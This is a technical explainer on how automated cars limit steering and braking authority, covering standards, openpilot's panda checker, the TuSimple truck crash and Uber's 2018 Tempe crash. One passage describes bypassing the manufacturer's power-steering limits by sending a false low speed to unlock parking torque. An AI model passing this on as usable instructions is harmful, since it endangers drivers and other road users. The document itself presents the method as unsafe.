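Limiting how much an automated car can steer doesn't protect against a loss of steering. In *Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving*, Kaihara, Kimura and colleagues (2020) at the steering manufacturer JTEKT calculated what happens when the steering motor fails in a bend. The front wheels straighten and the car runs towards the outside of the bend. It reaches the lane marking after 0.99 seconds in a 380-metre bend at 100 km/h, and after 0.74 seconds in an 88-metre bend at 50 km/h. The engineers set aside half a second for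 the car to settle once steering resumes, which leaves 0.49 seconds in the first bend and 0.24 in the second. That is too little time to rely on a driver, so they used a second controller that runs in parallel and takes over within 10 milliseconds.

### Limits in standards and regulations

The best-known numerical limits apply to driver assistance in production cars, where the driver, like a safety driver, has to watch the system and correct it.

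*Intelligent transport systems* (2014), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the lane-keeping standard better known as ISO 11270. *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) covers steering, and the newer *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that assist with steering and speed together. Countries negotiate these UN regulations at the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and the rules are binding in countries that apply them. The table gives the limits for passenger cars.

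| Text | Function | Lateral acceleration | Jerk, averaged over half a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 11270 | Lane keeping | 3 m/s² | 5 m/s³ (recommended) |
| United Nations Regulation 79 | Lane keeping | 3 m/s² | 5 m/s³ |
| United Nations Regulation 79 | Lane change on the driver's command | 1 m/s² beyond what the lane's curve requires, within the 3 m/s² total | 5 m/s³ |
| UNECE Regulation 171 | Lane keeping | 3 m/s² | 5 m/s³ |

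The lane-change rule is a published example of a limit on how far the car's lateral acceleration may depart from what the road's curve requires. If it departs by 1 m/s², the driver has about 1.2 seconds to react before the car strays more than 0.85 metres, compared with 0.82 seconds in the worked example.

Regulation 79 also requires the manufacturer of a lane-keeping system to specify a maximum lateral acceleration of at least 0.8 m/s² for speeds between 100 and 130 km/h. The 0.7 m/s² cap calculated above for a driver who takes 1.4 seconds to react would therefore be too low for a production car at 108 km/h.

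Regulation 79 limits how far the car may move during emergency steering. An automatic avoidance manoeuvre may not take the car across a lane marking. Where there is no marking, it may move the car at most 0.75 metres sideways. A distance limit directly protects the space beside the car, but it works only if the system measures the car's position correctly.

Regulation 79 requires that the driver be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms. At the rim of a steering wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, this force produces a torque of 9.5 newton metres. Drivers in the Jeep experiment could control sudden errors of only up to 1.7 newton metres, so the force limit ensures that a driver is strong enough to override the system but not that they can react in time.

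An early draft of these rules required manufacturers to suppress "excessive intervention". In its *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016), OICA, the international association of carmakers, asked for objective thresholds so that drivers could safely override the system. Regulation 171 goes further and requires the manufacturer to take the driver's potential reaction time into account. It lists limits on steering output as one way to keep the system controllable, alongside measures such as monitoring the driver and adjusting the car's position in its lane. It does not prescribe a reaction time, so the manufacturer has to justify one to the approval authority.

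A developer can use similar arithmetic to find how much speed the car loses through needless braking before the driver reacts. The relevant standard, ISO 15622, *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), covers adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed or a gap to the vehicle ahead. According to *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019), the standard's braking limit falls from 5 to 3.5 m/s² as speed rises, and its acceleration limit falls from 4 to 2 m/s². *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) gives the limit on average braking jerk as 5 m/s³ at speeds below 5 m/s and 2.5 m/s³ at speeds above 20 m/s.

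At motorway speed, braking under these limits takes 1.4 seconds to reach 3.5 m/s². In the 1.9 seconds that the successful Ingolstadt participants needed to override false braking, the car would lose about 15 km/h, less than half of what it would lose at the experiment's 5 m/s².

### One metre in 0.9 seconds

openpilot, driver-assistance software from the US company comma.ai, applies the ISO limits. Its documentation page *Safety* sets two main requirements: the driver must be able to retake control immediately with the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change course too quickly for the driver to react safely. According to the page, the ISO steering limits translate to 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation for one metre of sideways deviation.

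The formulas above give slightly different results. A car that accelerates sideways at 3 m/s² from the start covers one metre in 0.82 seconds. If it builds up to that acceleration with a jerk of at most 5 m/s³, it takes 1.10 seconds.

The half-second average in the ISO standard probably explains the difference. A limit of 5 m/s³ averaged over half a second allows the acceleration to change by 2.5 m/s² in that time, even all at once. If the acceleration jumps to 2.5 m/s², stays there for half a second and then rises to 3 m/s², the car covers one metre in 0.88 seconds. This rounds to openpilot's figure, although the documentation doesn't show how comma.ai calculated it.

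With such a jump and a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, the total deviation is 1.6 metres, twice as much as with a steady build-up. No car can change its acceleration instantly, but at 30 metres per second, turning the steering wheel only about six or seven degrees produces 2.5 m/s². A developer who relies on a gradual build-up should therefore limit jerk at every moment, or over a much shorter period than half a second.

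openpilot's figure also leaves out the correction. After 0.88 seconds the car is moving sideways at 2.4 m/s, and a driver who starts to correct then will need almost another metre to stop the drift.

### When the cap makes the car run wide

The Ingolstadt simulator experiment, in which the car ran wide in a bend, was based on tests on a real road. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes how the researchers drove a winding country road with Volkswagen's Travel Assist and Tesla's Autopilot. They found that the cars could enter the oncoming lane in tight bends because the systems were limited to 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration. The cars neither braked nor steered back into their lane. The researchers report that the warning to take over came about a second after the car had crossed the centre line.

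A bend with a radius of 190 metres, like the one in the simulator, requires a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² at 86 km/h if the road isn't banked. At 90 km/h, a car limited to 3 m/s² falls short by about 0.3 m/s² and takes roughly 2.4 seconds to drift 0.85 metres, so a driver who notices the drift has time to correct it.

The warning comes late partly because of the rules. When a lane-keeping system reaches its lateral acceleration limit, Regulation 79 requires it to keep assisting and to warn the driver once a front tyre starts to cross the lane marking. The regulation doesn't require an earlier warning, even though the system could compare its speed with the curvature of the bend ahead.

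Regulators have considered raising the cap. AVERE, the European association for electric mobility, proposed in *UN R79* (2020) to allow 4 m/s² up to 60 km/h, falling steadily to 3 m/s² at 80 km/h. The higher values would have applied only above 4°C and without heavy rain. At 60 km/h, a car could then have followed a bend with a radius of 69 metres instead of 93. The United Kingdom's proposal, also called *UN R79* (2020), would have let a system exceed the cap when it could not otherwise stay in its lane, for example in a tightening bend.

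In 2021, France, the United Kingdom and the European Commission supported a revised version of AVERE's proposal. The Netherlands opposed it because drivers might rely too much on the system or become confused about what it was doing. GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, put the proposal on hold.

Slowing down before the bend solves the problem without giving the software more steering authority. Regulation 171 keeps the 3 m/s² cap but requires the system to be able to adapt the car's speed to the road's curvature. A test car with a steering limit needs the same ability, or its safety driver will have to take over in bends that the software could otherwise handle.

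### Testing the limit on drivers

A developer can also find the limit by testing how large a steering error drivers can correct. *Controllability of Active Steering System Hazards* (Reinelt and Lundquist, 2006) discusses this for active steering, in which a fault can turn the front wheels to a different angle from the one intended. Early in development, engineers often estimate controllability from worst-case risk graphs. Later they need to know how large a deviation a driver can control and for how long. The limit can't be zero, because even a steering controller with no fault always leaves a small difference between the intended and actual angles.

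In a typical test of this kind, the experimenters inject steering errors of different sizes and durations and record how far the car strays. The largest error that keeps the car within an acceptable distance is a candidate for the limit. The Jeep experiment used a similar method and produced limits on both the strength of a command and how fast it grows.

Driver tests include effects that the formula leaves out, such as the resistance of a hand resting on the wheel and the time it takes to turn the wheel. They also show when drivers overcorrect. But the results apply only to the situations tested. For example, a sudden loss of steering angle makes the car run wide in an ordinary bend, but it may help if the rear of the car is already sliding outwards, because the driver would have to reduce the steering angle anyway.

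The number of participants limits what a test can establish. If all 60 drivers in a test control an error, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5% (at 95% confidence). A developer who wants a lower failure rate has to test many more people or set the limit well below the largest error that everyone controlled.

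## How is the limit enforced inside the car?

A developer who has worked out a limit still has to apply it to every command the driving software sends. It is safer to do this with a separate checker between the driving software and the car's steering and brakes than within the driving software itself. The easiest way is to add a last step to the driving software that reduces excessive commands, but a single bug could then produce a violent steering command and also skip that step.

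Robotaxi companies publish few details of their checkers, but the code for openpilot's checker is public. openpilot is a driver-assistance system that people install in their own cars. It isn't a prototype of a driverless car, but it depends on its driver much as a test car depends on its safety driver, so its checker has to solve the same problem.

### From the camera to the steering motor

openpilot runs on a small computer with cameras, which the owner mounts behind the windscreen. A neural network predicts where the car should drive. Another program turns that path into a torque or an angle for the steering, depending on the model of car, and sends it as a message.

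The message first reaches the panda, a circuit board with its own processor. If the message passes the panda's checks, the panda puts it on the CAN bus, the network the car's control units use to communicate. The power-steering controller reads the message and drives the motor. According to *opendbc*, the documentation for comma.ai's car-control software, a wiring harness intercepts the messages from the car's original driver assistance, which openpilot replaces.

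In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai explains that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network or anything else running on the main computer. An owner can swap the driving model or retune the steering, and the panda's limits still apply. This separation is even more useful in a test car, where the driving software changes constantly, because a checker that stays the same doesn't need a full set of new tests after every update.

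The panda's code can be short because it only compares a few numbers, such as the latest command, the previous command and the car's speed, with fixed limits, and doesn't have to analyze the road. comma.ai tests this code for every supported car variant, and the tests have to execute every line. Nobody can test a neural network that thoroughly, because the roads it might be used on vary endlessly.

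However, executing every line doesn't prove the limits are right or that the hardware will work. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, and comma.ai says power steering has to meet ASIL D, the strictest grade. The panda doesn't meet it. If the panda fails, only the limits the carmaker built into the steering still protect the driver.

A checker also needs reliable inputs. If it takes the car's speed from the driving software, an error in that software can corrupt the command and loosen the limit at the same time. Reading the speed from the car's own sensors is better, but those can fail too. A 2026 openpilot release added detection of invalid wheel-speed readings on Toyotas.

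### Permission to steer

When the panda powers up, it can send nothing to the car until the software selects a safety mode. In the versions it releases, comma.ai disables some of the more permissive modes.

After that, a variable called "controls allowed" determines whether the panda passes control messages to the car. It becomes true when the driver turns on cruise control and false when the driver cancels it or presses the brake. This meets openpilot's requirement that the driver can retake control immediately. The brake pedal works even if the driving software has crashed or keeps sending commands, because the panda blocks those commands.

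Pressing the brake pedal cancels the automated steering as well as the automated acceleration. A driver who brakes in a bend because the vehicle ahead has slowed must therefore start steering at the same moment. A safety driver can practise this, but it may surprise an owner.

Pressing the accelerator originally cancelled openpilot too, unless the owner chose otherwise, and current versions still offer the choice. Drivers can also turn the wheel against the motor. To make this easier, comma.ai advises people who adapt openpilot to a new car to limit the motor's torque further when the driver is steering against it.

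### Torque, angle and rate

openpilot's published code for Toyotas shows what limits look like in practice. These are the limits that the driving software applies to its own commands before the panda checks them.

On most of these cars, openpilot commands a torque of up to 1,500 internal units in either direction. Each message can raise the torque by at most 15 units, so it takes one second to go from zero to the maximum. Torque can fall faster, by 25 units per message, so it takes 0.6 seconds to drop from the maximum to zero. The command also can't differ by more than 350 units from the torque the motor is producing. The software limits acceleration to 1.5 m/s² and braking to 3.5 m/s², although according to a comment in the code, 2 m/s² of acceleration would be allowed.

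The slow build-up leaves the driver a smaller deviation to correct. Suppose full torque produces a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² at the car's current speed and the driver reacts after 0.8 seconds. By the formulas from the previous section, the car strays about 0.4 metres with the slow build-up, half as far as with a jerk of 5 m/s³.

But the same torque turns some cars more sharply than others, and its effect changes with speed, so a developer who limits torque has to test how the car responds. comma.ai says it added the panda's limits on assistance messages after injecting faulty commands.

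Some newer Toyotas, such as the 2023 RAV4, accept a steering angle instead of a torque. At 75 mph, openpilot's code lets the steering wheel turn away from centre at about 7.5 degrees per second and return at 13, which produces jerk of about 2 and 3.5 m/s³, according to a comment in the code. At low speed, the permitted rates are 15 and 18 degrees per second. If the software wrongly applied these limits at 75 mph, the jerk would be about 4 and 4.9 m/s³, just below the 5 m/s³ that ISO recommends. The power steering's own limits are stricter, according to the same comment. An error in the speed reading would therefore use up the safety margin without immediately causing a manoeuvre the driver couldn't correct.

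A table of permitted rates is only a rough way to limit lateral acceleration across a wide range of speeds. In a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase and a steering ratio of 15 to 1, reaching a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² requires turning the steering wheel about 70 degrees at 36 km/h, but only 8 degrees at 108 km/h.

comma.ai addressed this when it added support for Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. According to *openpilot 0.9.9*, its release notes from June 2025, it redesigned the angle check so that the maximum lateral acceleration and jerk stay the same at every speed. It planned to move Ford, Nissan and newer Toyota models to the same method.

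All these checks apply to commands, but a car can respond to a command more sharply or later than expected. The delay varies between cars of the same model, so the 2025 release also began measuring it in each car. openpilot has since added checks for excessive actuation, meaning steering, braking or acceleration that is harder than it should be. comma.ai forbids people who publish modified versions to disable or weaken these checks. According to *Safety*, the company bans offenders and their users from its servers.

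### Three ways to command the steering

The checker's task also depends on how the developer sends commands to the power steering. comma.ai describes three methods, which differ mainly in how much of the manufacturer's own protection they leave in place.

The official version of openpilot uses only the messages that the manufacturer designed for driver assistance. The power-steering controller limits the torque it will apply in response, usually according to speed. Documentation from comma.ai said that this limit is so low on some Hondas that no message can make the controller jerk the wheel.

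The second method is to intercept the torque sensor. Power steering measures how hard the driver is twisting the wheel and adds torque from a motor. A device wired between the sensor and the controller can change the measurement so that the motor responds as if the driver were turning the wheel. The limits on assistance messages no longer apply, and the motor is strong enough to overpower a human. comma.ai says that Waymo controlled its early cars this way. comma.ai thinks the method can be safe but requires experience with ASIL D hardware and software, and it isn't comfortable using it.

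The builder of such a device therefore has to supply the limits. MoreTorque's *Torque Interceptor 2*, the manual for one sold to openpilot users, describes a fixed maximum torque, a lower maximum when the driver pushes on the wheel, and a limit on how fast the torque changes. The last limit should prevent a car driving straight from leaving a 3.7-metre lane in less than 1.7 seconds. A car 1.9 metres wide has 0.9 metres to spare on each side of such a lane, so the driver gets nearly twice as long as under openpilot's limit of one metre in 0.9 seconds. Each of the device's microcontrollers calculates the limits, and the panda and openpilot apply them too.

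The third method is to misuse the parking mode. A car that parks itself needs a lot of steering torque, because the wheels are hard to turn when the car is barely moving. Some experimenters get this torque on the road by sending the power steering a false speed of about 5 mph. At motorway speed, the motor can then turn the wheels fast enough to throw the car off the road or roll it over before the driver reacts. The steering normally gives way when it detects that the driver is turning the wheel, but comma.ai warns that this won't protect the driver here.

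comma.ai tried this in a Toyota Prius on a closed airstrip, injecting faulty commands to find the worst case. The engineer who described the test thought the car was going to roll over. It didn't, and he credited the Prius's good handling in sudden swerves. This is one engineer's account of one car, without measurements, but nobody needs many trials to conclude that the method doesn't belong on public roads.

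An external checker can't make parking mode safe either. To limit how fast the wheel turns, it would have to read the car's steering-angle sensor. That sensor can glitch, and the manufacturer didn't design it for this purpose. A limit inside the power steering can use the motor's movement instead. A test-car developer who bypasses the manufacturer's limits therefore has to build and test a replacement of the same quality.

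The override also fails if the steering motor overpowers the driver, as happened to most drivers given the strong motor in a simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues. The force needed to override lane support varies even among production cars. *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems*, a study by the Australasian crash-test programme ANCAP, lists a high override force among the signs that drivers are likely to find a system unpleasant.

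### Reducing, blocking or disengaging

When a command exceeds the limit, a checker can reduce it to the permitted maximum, which engineers call clipping. It can also block the command, or disengage the whole system and alert the driver.

Clipping changes the car's behaviour least. If the software requests a lateral acceleration of 3.2 m/s² in a bend and the limit is 3, the car runs slightly wide and the driver can correct it. Dataspeed (2022) is the manual for a controller that turns speed and path commands into pedal and steering movements. It describes a gentler variant, in which the controller smooths sharp changes in the requested speed. The user sets the maximum forward and lateral acceleration, so a test-car developer would have to ensure that the driving software can't change those settings.

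The drawback of clipping is that the car still follows a mistaken command, only in a reduced form. If the software mistakes a shadow for the edge of the road, the car keeps turning as sharply as the limit allows until the driver intervenes. The driver may not know that the checker has acted, so the developer should at least record every clipped command.

Blocking stops an excessive command completely, but the steering controller then has no new command to follow. If a legitimate turn slightly exceeded the limit, the car could lose all its steering assistance. To avoid this, openpilot's driving software clips its own commands, and the panda blocks any that are still too large. As long as the software works properly, the panda should rarely have to intervene.

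Disengaging leaves the driver to correct the car's path, but on a straight road it can reduce how far the car strays. Suppose a faulty command makes the car's lateral acceleration rise at 5 m/s³, and the driver reacts after one second and corrects at 3 m/s². If the checker clips the command at 3 m/s², the car strays 1.5 metres. If the checker disengages at 3 m/s² and the wheels straighten immediately, it strays about 0.7 metres. The driver still has to stop a sideways drift of 0.9 m/s, because straightening the wheels doesn't point the car back along the road. The ANCAP study warns of a similar problem with lane support, where the sideways speed left after a correction can put the occupants in further danger.

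Disengaging in a bend can create the error. Above 25.2 km/h, Route 25's safety monitor disengages at a steering-wheel angle of 175 degrees, which for the car in the example above gives a turn with a radius of about 13 metres, as at a street corner. If the software is taking that corner correctly but a little too fast, and the wheels straighten when the monitor disengages it, the car runs almost two metres wide within a second. Real steering takes time to straighten, so the car would drift less at first. But the driver has to take over during an alarm, with the steering wheel nearly half a turn from centre and the car no longer following the corner. The wheel may also be moving. Before steering, the driver also has to work out whether the software was making a mistake or only exceeding a limit.

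Sirgabsou and colleagues, who analysed Route 25's monitor, proposed that the car warn the driver before it disengages, explain why in plain language and confirm when the intervention is over. An advance warning is realistic for the monitor's 40 km/h speed threshold, which a car approaches gradually. It is much harder for a sudden steering error, which would get worse if the system waited for the driver to read a message.

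Safety engineers developed these proposals in a desk analysis, working through three situations on standard worksheets. The study tested whether engineers could use the method, not whether the proposed warnings help drivers cope.

When the automated system commands too much steering in a bend, clipping the command and sounding an alert at once seems safer than disengaging. The car keeps most of the steering it needs, and the driver can take over without a sudden change in how the wheel feels. Disengaging makes more sense when the command can't be trusted at all, such as when the computer that sent it has crashed.

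### TuSimple's outdated command

On 6 April 2022, a self-driving truck from the US developer TuSimple veered left on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, and hit a concrete barrier. A safety driver and a test engineer were on board, and nobody was injured.

Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022) quotes TuSimple's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. According to the report, the two employees tried to engage the automated driving system although its computer "had not been initialized" and the system wasn't functional. The truck's left front corner touched the barrier before the safety driver took over the steering. The contact scuffed a tyre and damaged a radar unit.

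The truck turned because its system executed a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old and should have been erased, according to an internal company document cited in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022). At 65 mph, a truck covers about 4.4 kilometres in that time.

TuSimple blamed human error, because the people in the cab hadn't restarted the system properly. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, including Philip Koopman, told the newspaper that this was misleading, since common safeguards would have prevented the crash. They listed three: the safety driver shouldn't be able to engage a system that isn't working properly, the truck shouldn't respond to a command that is even a few hundredths of a second old, and the system should never turn so sharply at 65 mph.

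Only the last of these is an authority limit. It would have made the turn gentler and given the safety driver more time, but the truck would still have steered left for no reason. The other two would have stopped the command from reaching the steering. Checking a command's age is the most direct remedy, because an outdated command can be dangerous even when its size is normal. The software might have calculated it for a bend the truck had already passed.

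The check also has to run separately from the driving computer's own software, because if that computer hasn't started properly, a check inside it may not be running either. A separate checker with its own clock can compare each command's creation time with the current time and block commands that are too old. It should also block all commands until the driving computer reports that it is ready. After the crash, TuSimple changed its system so that people can engage it only when it is fully functional. A former engineer told The Wall Street Journal that this change was long overdue.

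The Wall Street Journal also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that TuSimple's safety drivers had complained that turning the steering wheel didn't always shut off the self-driving system. Management dismissed their concerns, these people said. A company spokesman replied that TuSimple seeks out and reviews the risks its employees identify. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether this override failed in the Tucson crash, but a steering limit that relies on the driver to take over offers little protection if the override is unreliable.

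The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucks, investigated the crash and closed the case without a penalty, as TuSimple (2023) announced. NHTSA didn't open its own investigation. According to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*, the company had by then acknowledged that both its computer system and the safety driver were responsible.

### When doing nothing is unsafe

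If a checker blocks a command or disengages the system, the car no longer steers or brakes on its own. comma.ai considers this acceptable because, in a system with a supervising driver, "doing nothing is always a safe option". The driver may rely on openpilot not to jerk the wheel or keep acting after the driver presses the brake, but must never rely on it to start or continue an action.

This premise keeps the panda simple. It only checks whether an action is too strong, not whether the situation requires one, so it doesn't need cameras or a model of the traffic. For the same reason, it can't protect anyone from a system that fails to act. It also can't detect a wrong command within the limits, such as a gentle turn towards a parked lorry.

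In a bend, doing nothing has the same effect as the steering failure that JTEKT's engineers analysed. If the steering suddenly straightens at 108 km/h in the previous section's 500-metre bend, the car drifts outwards by about 0.6 metres in 0.8 seconds. An alert driver with a hand on the wheel can correct that, although the car may touch the lane marking. A driver who looks away for two seconds will be 3.6 metres off course, a full lane width.

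Failing to brake is similar. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 5 m/s² and the test car keeps its speed, the gap shrinks by 10 metres in the first two seconds and by another 30 in the next two. In the Tempe crash, the car's failure to brake was fatal because the safety driver wasn't watching the road.

Doing nothing is therefore safe only while the driver is ready to act. comma.ai's first safety principle is that the driver must always pay attention. But the camera-based system that monitors the driver runs on the main computer and uses its own neural network. If that computer fails, the panda can still enforce the steering limits, but it can't detect whether the driver is looking at a phone. comma.ai claims that openpilot's functional safety doesn't depend on the neural network or the main computer. This claim applies to blocking excessive commands and responding to the brake pedal, but not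 to making sure the driver is paying attention.

Phone use is a problem among openpilot's drivers. In 2026 comma.ai improved its phone detection and compared the same 71 devices before and after the change. Time spent on the phone while openpilot was steering fell significantly. The comparison had no control group, and it covered 60 days before the change but only 20 after it, so the improvement may not last. The devices also ran test versions of the software, whose users may not be typical. Still, the drop suggests that monitoring can change what drivers do, and it confirms that some of them had been using their phones while they were supposed to be supervising the car.

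A test-car developer can set a higher standard by employing trained safety drivers and adding a second person to watch them. The developer can also give the attention check its own camera and processor, making it as independent as the steering check. If the driver stops watching, the attention check needs to alert them first and, if that fails, have the system keep steering while it brings the car to a stop. Disengaging the system immediately would leave nobody in control of the car, because the driver isn't ready to take over.

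## What did Uber's limits on emergency braking do in the 2018 Tempe crash?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was walking her bicycle across the road. Uber's software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had designed it not to brake for the first second. The safety driver was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact, and braked only after the car had hit Herzberg.

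The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents and recommends changes, but it can't require them. The main sources on the crash are the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its *Vehicle Automation Report*, which concentrates on the software.

### How the software handled an emergency

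The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own automated driving system. Uber defined an emergency as any situation where preventing a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³.

The braking cap was fairly generous, at about 70% of what the Volvo could achieve on a good surface and twice what the ISO standard allows adaptive cruise control at high speed. The jerk limit was more restrictive, because with it the brakes took 1.4 seconds to build up to the cap.

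When the software detected an emergency, it began what Uber called action suppression. For one second it held back its planned braking while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The safety driver could take over during that second, but the car gave no signal that the delay had begun.

If the driver didn't act and the hazard remained, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

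The car would rarely have braked hard after the delay. An emergency by definition required more braking than the limits allowed, and a second later, with the car still moving at nearly the same speed, it would require even more. Braking within the limits could prevent the collision only if the situation had eased, for example because the pedestrian had moved out of the way. If the danger was real and persisted, the car would brake gently and still crash unless the driver intervened.

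Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because false positives could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. Uber relied on the safety driver to deal with real emergencies. It required drivers to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake pedal, and to intervene if a collision was imminent. The car gave them no alert, so they had to judge from the road alone when to intervene.

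Needless braking might have worried Uber because other vehicles often hit its test cars from behind. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, the test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind and eight times in a sideswipe. In two others, passing pedestrians damaged stationary test cars. A test car also struck a bent bollard that was sticking into its lane, and a safety driver who swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle hit a parked car.

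Sudden braking makes rear-end crashes more likely, but the NTSB doesn't report how many of the 25 followed a false positive, or whether the test car braked hard before any of them. So we can't tell from the record whether action suppression prevented more harm than it caused.

### The last six seconds

The table shows what the car's data recorded. The lidar is a laser scanner that measures the distance to objects.

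| Time | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s before impact | 44 mph | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 s | 45 mph | The lidar detects her. The software now classifies her as an unknown object and assumes she is stationary. |
| 4.2 s | 45 mph | The software classifies her as a vehicle again, still stationary. |
| 3.9 s | 45 mph | It predicts that this vehicle will continue along the lane to the left of the car. |
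| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object. |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | The software classifies her as a stationary bicycle, and a tenth of a second later as one travelling along the left lane. |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her to the right. |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | It classifies her as a bicycle moving into the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and action suppression begins. |
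| 0.2 s | 41 mph | Suppression ends. The software sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown. |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The safety driver turns the wheel, which disengages the system. |
| 0.7 s after impact | 37 mph | The safety driver brakes. |

The car slowed by about 6 mph before the impact, mostly for a planned right turn at the junction ahead rather than in response to Herzberg. The NTSB couldn't establish whether the gentle slowdown planned 0.2 seconds before impact had started before the driver took the wheel.

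The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018 gives slightly different figures from the final report, with the system recognizing the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact and Uber's threshold for emergency braking at 6.5 m/s². It also describes the design more simply, saying that Uber had not enabled emergency braking under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", and that the system was not designed to alert the driver. The final report describes a one-second delay followed by a conditional response, and an alert that came too late to help.

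Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn't Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018), a Bloomberg story, misapplied Uber's explanation about erratic behaviour to Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking. The explanation concerned emergency braking by Uber's own software. Uber had also switched off Volvo's system, but for other reasons.

### Why the software recognised the danger so late

Uber's software used an object's classification and previous positions to predict where the object would go. For example, it generally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions and treated the object as new. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

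The software also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted Herzberg's path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The sensors followed her for more than four seconds as she walked steadily across the road, but the software kept discarding the positions that would have shown her path.

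The car could have stopped within its own limits if the software had predicted Herzberg's path about a second earlier. A car travelling at 45 mph stops in about 42 metres if its braking builds up at 5 m/s³ to 7 m/s², and the Volvo was that far away about 2.2 seconds before the impact. The software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before the impact. If it had predicted then that she would cross the car's lane, the car could have stopped several metres short of her. This wouldn't have counted as an emergency, so action suppression would not have begun.

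The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from these weaknesses, which it should have anticipated. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company trained its safety drivers to expect jaywalkers, and the drivers told investigators that they encountered them, but the software had no provision for jaywalkers.

### How much the limits added to the impact speed

The NTSB didn't estimate how fast the car would have been going at impact if Uber's software had braked as soon as it recognised the emergency, but the recorded speed and time allow a rough calculation. At 43 mph, a car covers 23 metres in 1.2 seconds. The table assumes that braking starts 23 metres before the point of impact and builds up at the jerk limit.

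| Response | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking, jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | about 34 mph |
| Immediate braking, jerk limit of 20 m/s³, braking cap of 7 m/s² | about 22 mph |
| Immediate braking, jerk limit of 20 m/s³, braking at 9 m/s² | about 12 mph |

Uber adopted the 20 m/s³ jerk limit after the crash. The last row uses roughly the hardest braking the car could achieve on that road, according to Tempe police tests.

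These estimates leave out that the car was already slowing for its turn. Including that slowing, and the slightly shorter distance it implies, lowers the 34 mph estimate to about 31 mph and barely changes the other two.

The jerk limit made the largest difference. At 5 m/s³, braking would have reached only about 6.5 m/s² by the time of the impact, so the 7 m/s² cap would have had no effect. With the higher jerk limit, the impact speed would have fallen by another 12 mph.

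A car at 22 mph has about a third of the kinetic energy it has at 39 mph. It would also have reached the point of impact about a third of a second later, when Herzberg would have been roughly half a metre further across the road. She might still have been hit, and nobody can know whether she would have survived the slower impact.

Uber would have had to change two rules to get even the first of these reductions. If it had removed only the one-second delay, the software would have calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that it couldn't prevent the collision within its limits, and would have slowed the car gently. If Uber had kept the delay but allowed hard braking to lessen an impact, the brakes would have had only 0.2 seconds to work and would have slowed the car by less than 1 mph, even with the higher jerk limit.

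The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be technically reasonable, because a system under development will produce false alarms. But it concluded that preventing the car from braking hard when a crash was unavoidable made testing on public roads riskier.

*NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, a commentary on the preliminary findings, argues that leaving emergency braking to a safety driver may be acceptable but that failing to alert the driver was very odd. It suggests that a driver alerted 1.3 seconds before impact might have needed half a second or more to react, but would have hit Herzberg at a much lower speed.

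An alert at the start of action suppression, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have helped only if the driver reacted very quickly. If the driver had fully applied the brakes half a second after the alert, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 25 mph. If the driver had taken a full second, which is quick for someone taken by surprise, the speed would have been nearly 39 mph, about the same as in the actual crash. The alert was worth having, but it could not have made up for the system recognizing the danger so late.

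### Volvo's automatic braking

The XC90 came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's system was in control.

Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons for this. Their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals. Also, if both systems sent braking commands, the car's brake module had no way to prioritize one over the other.

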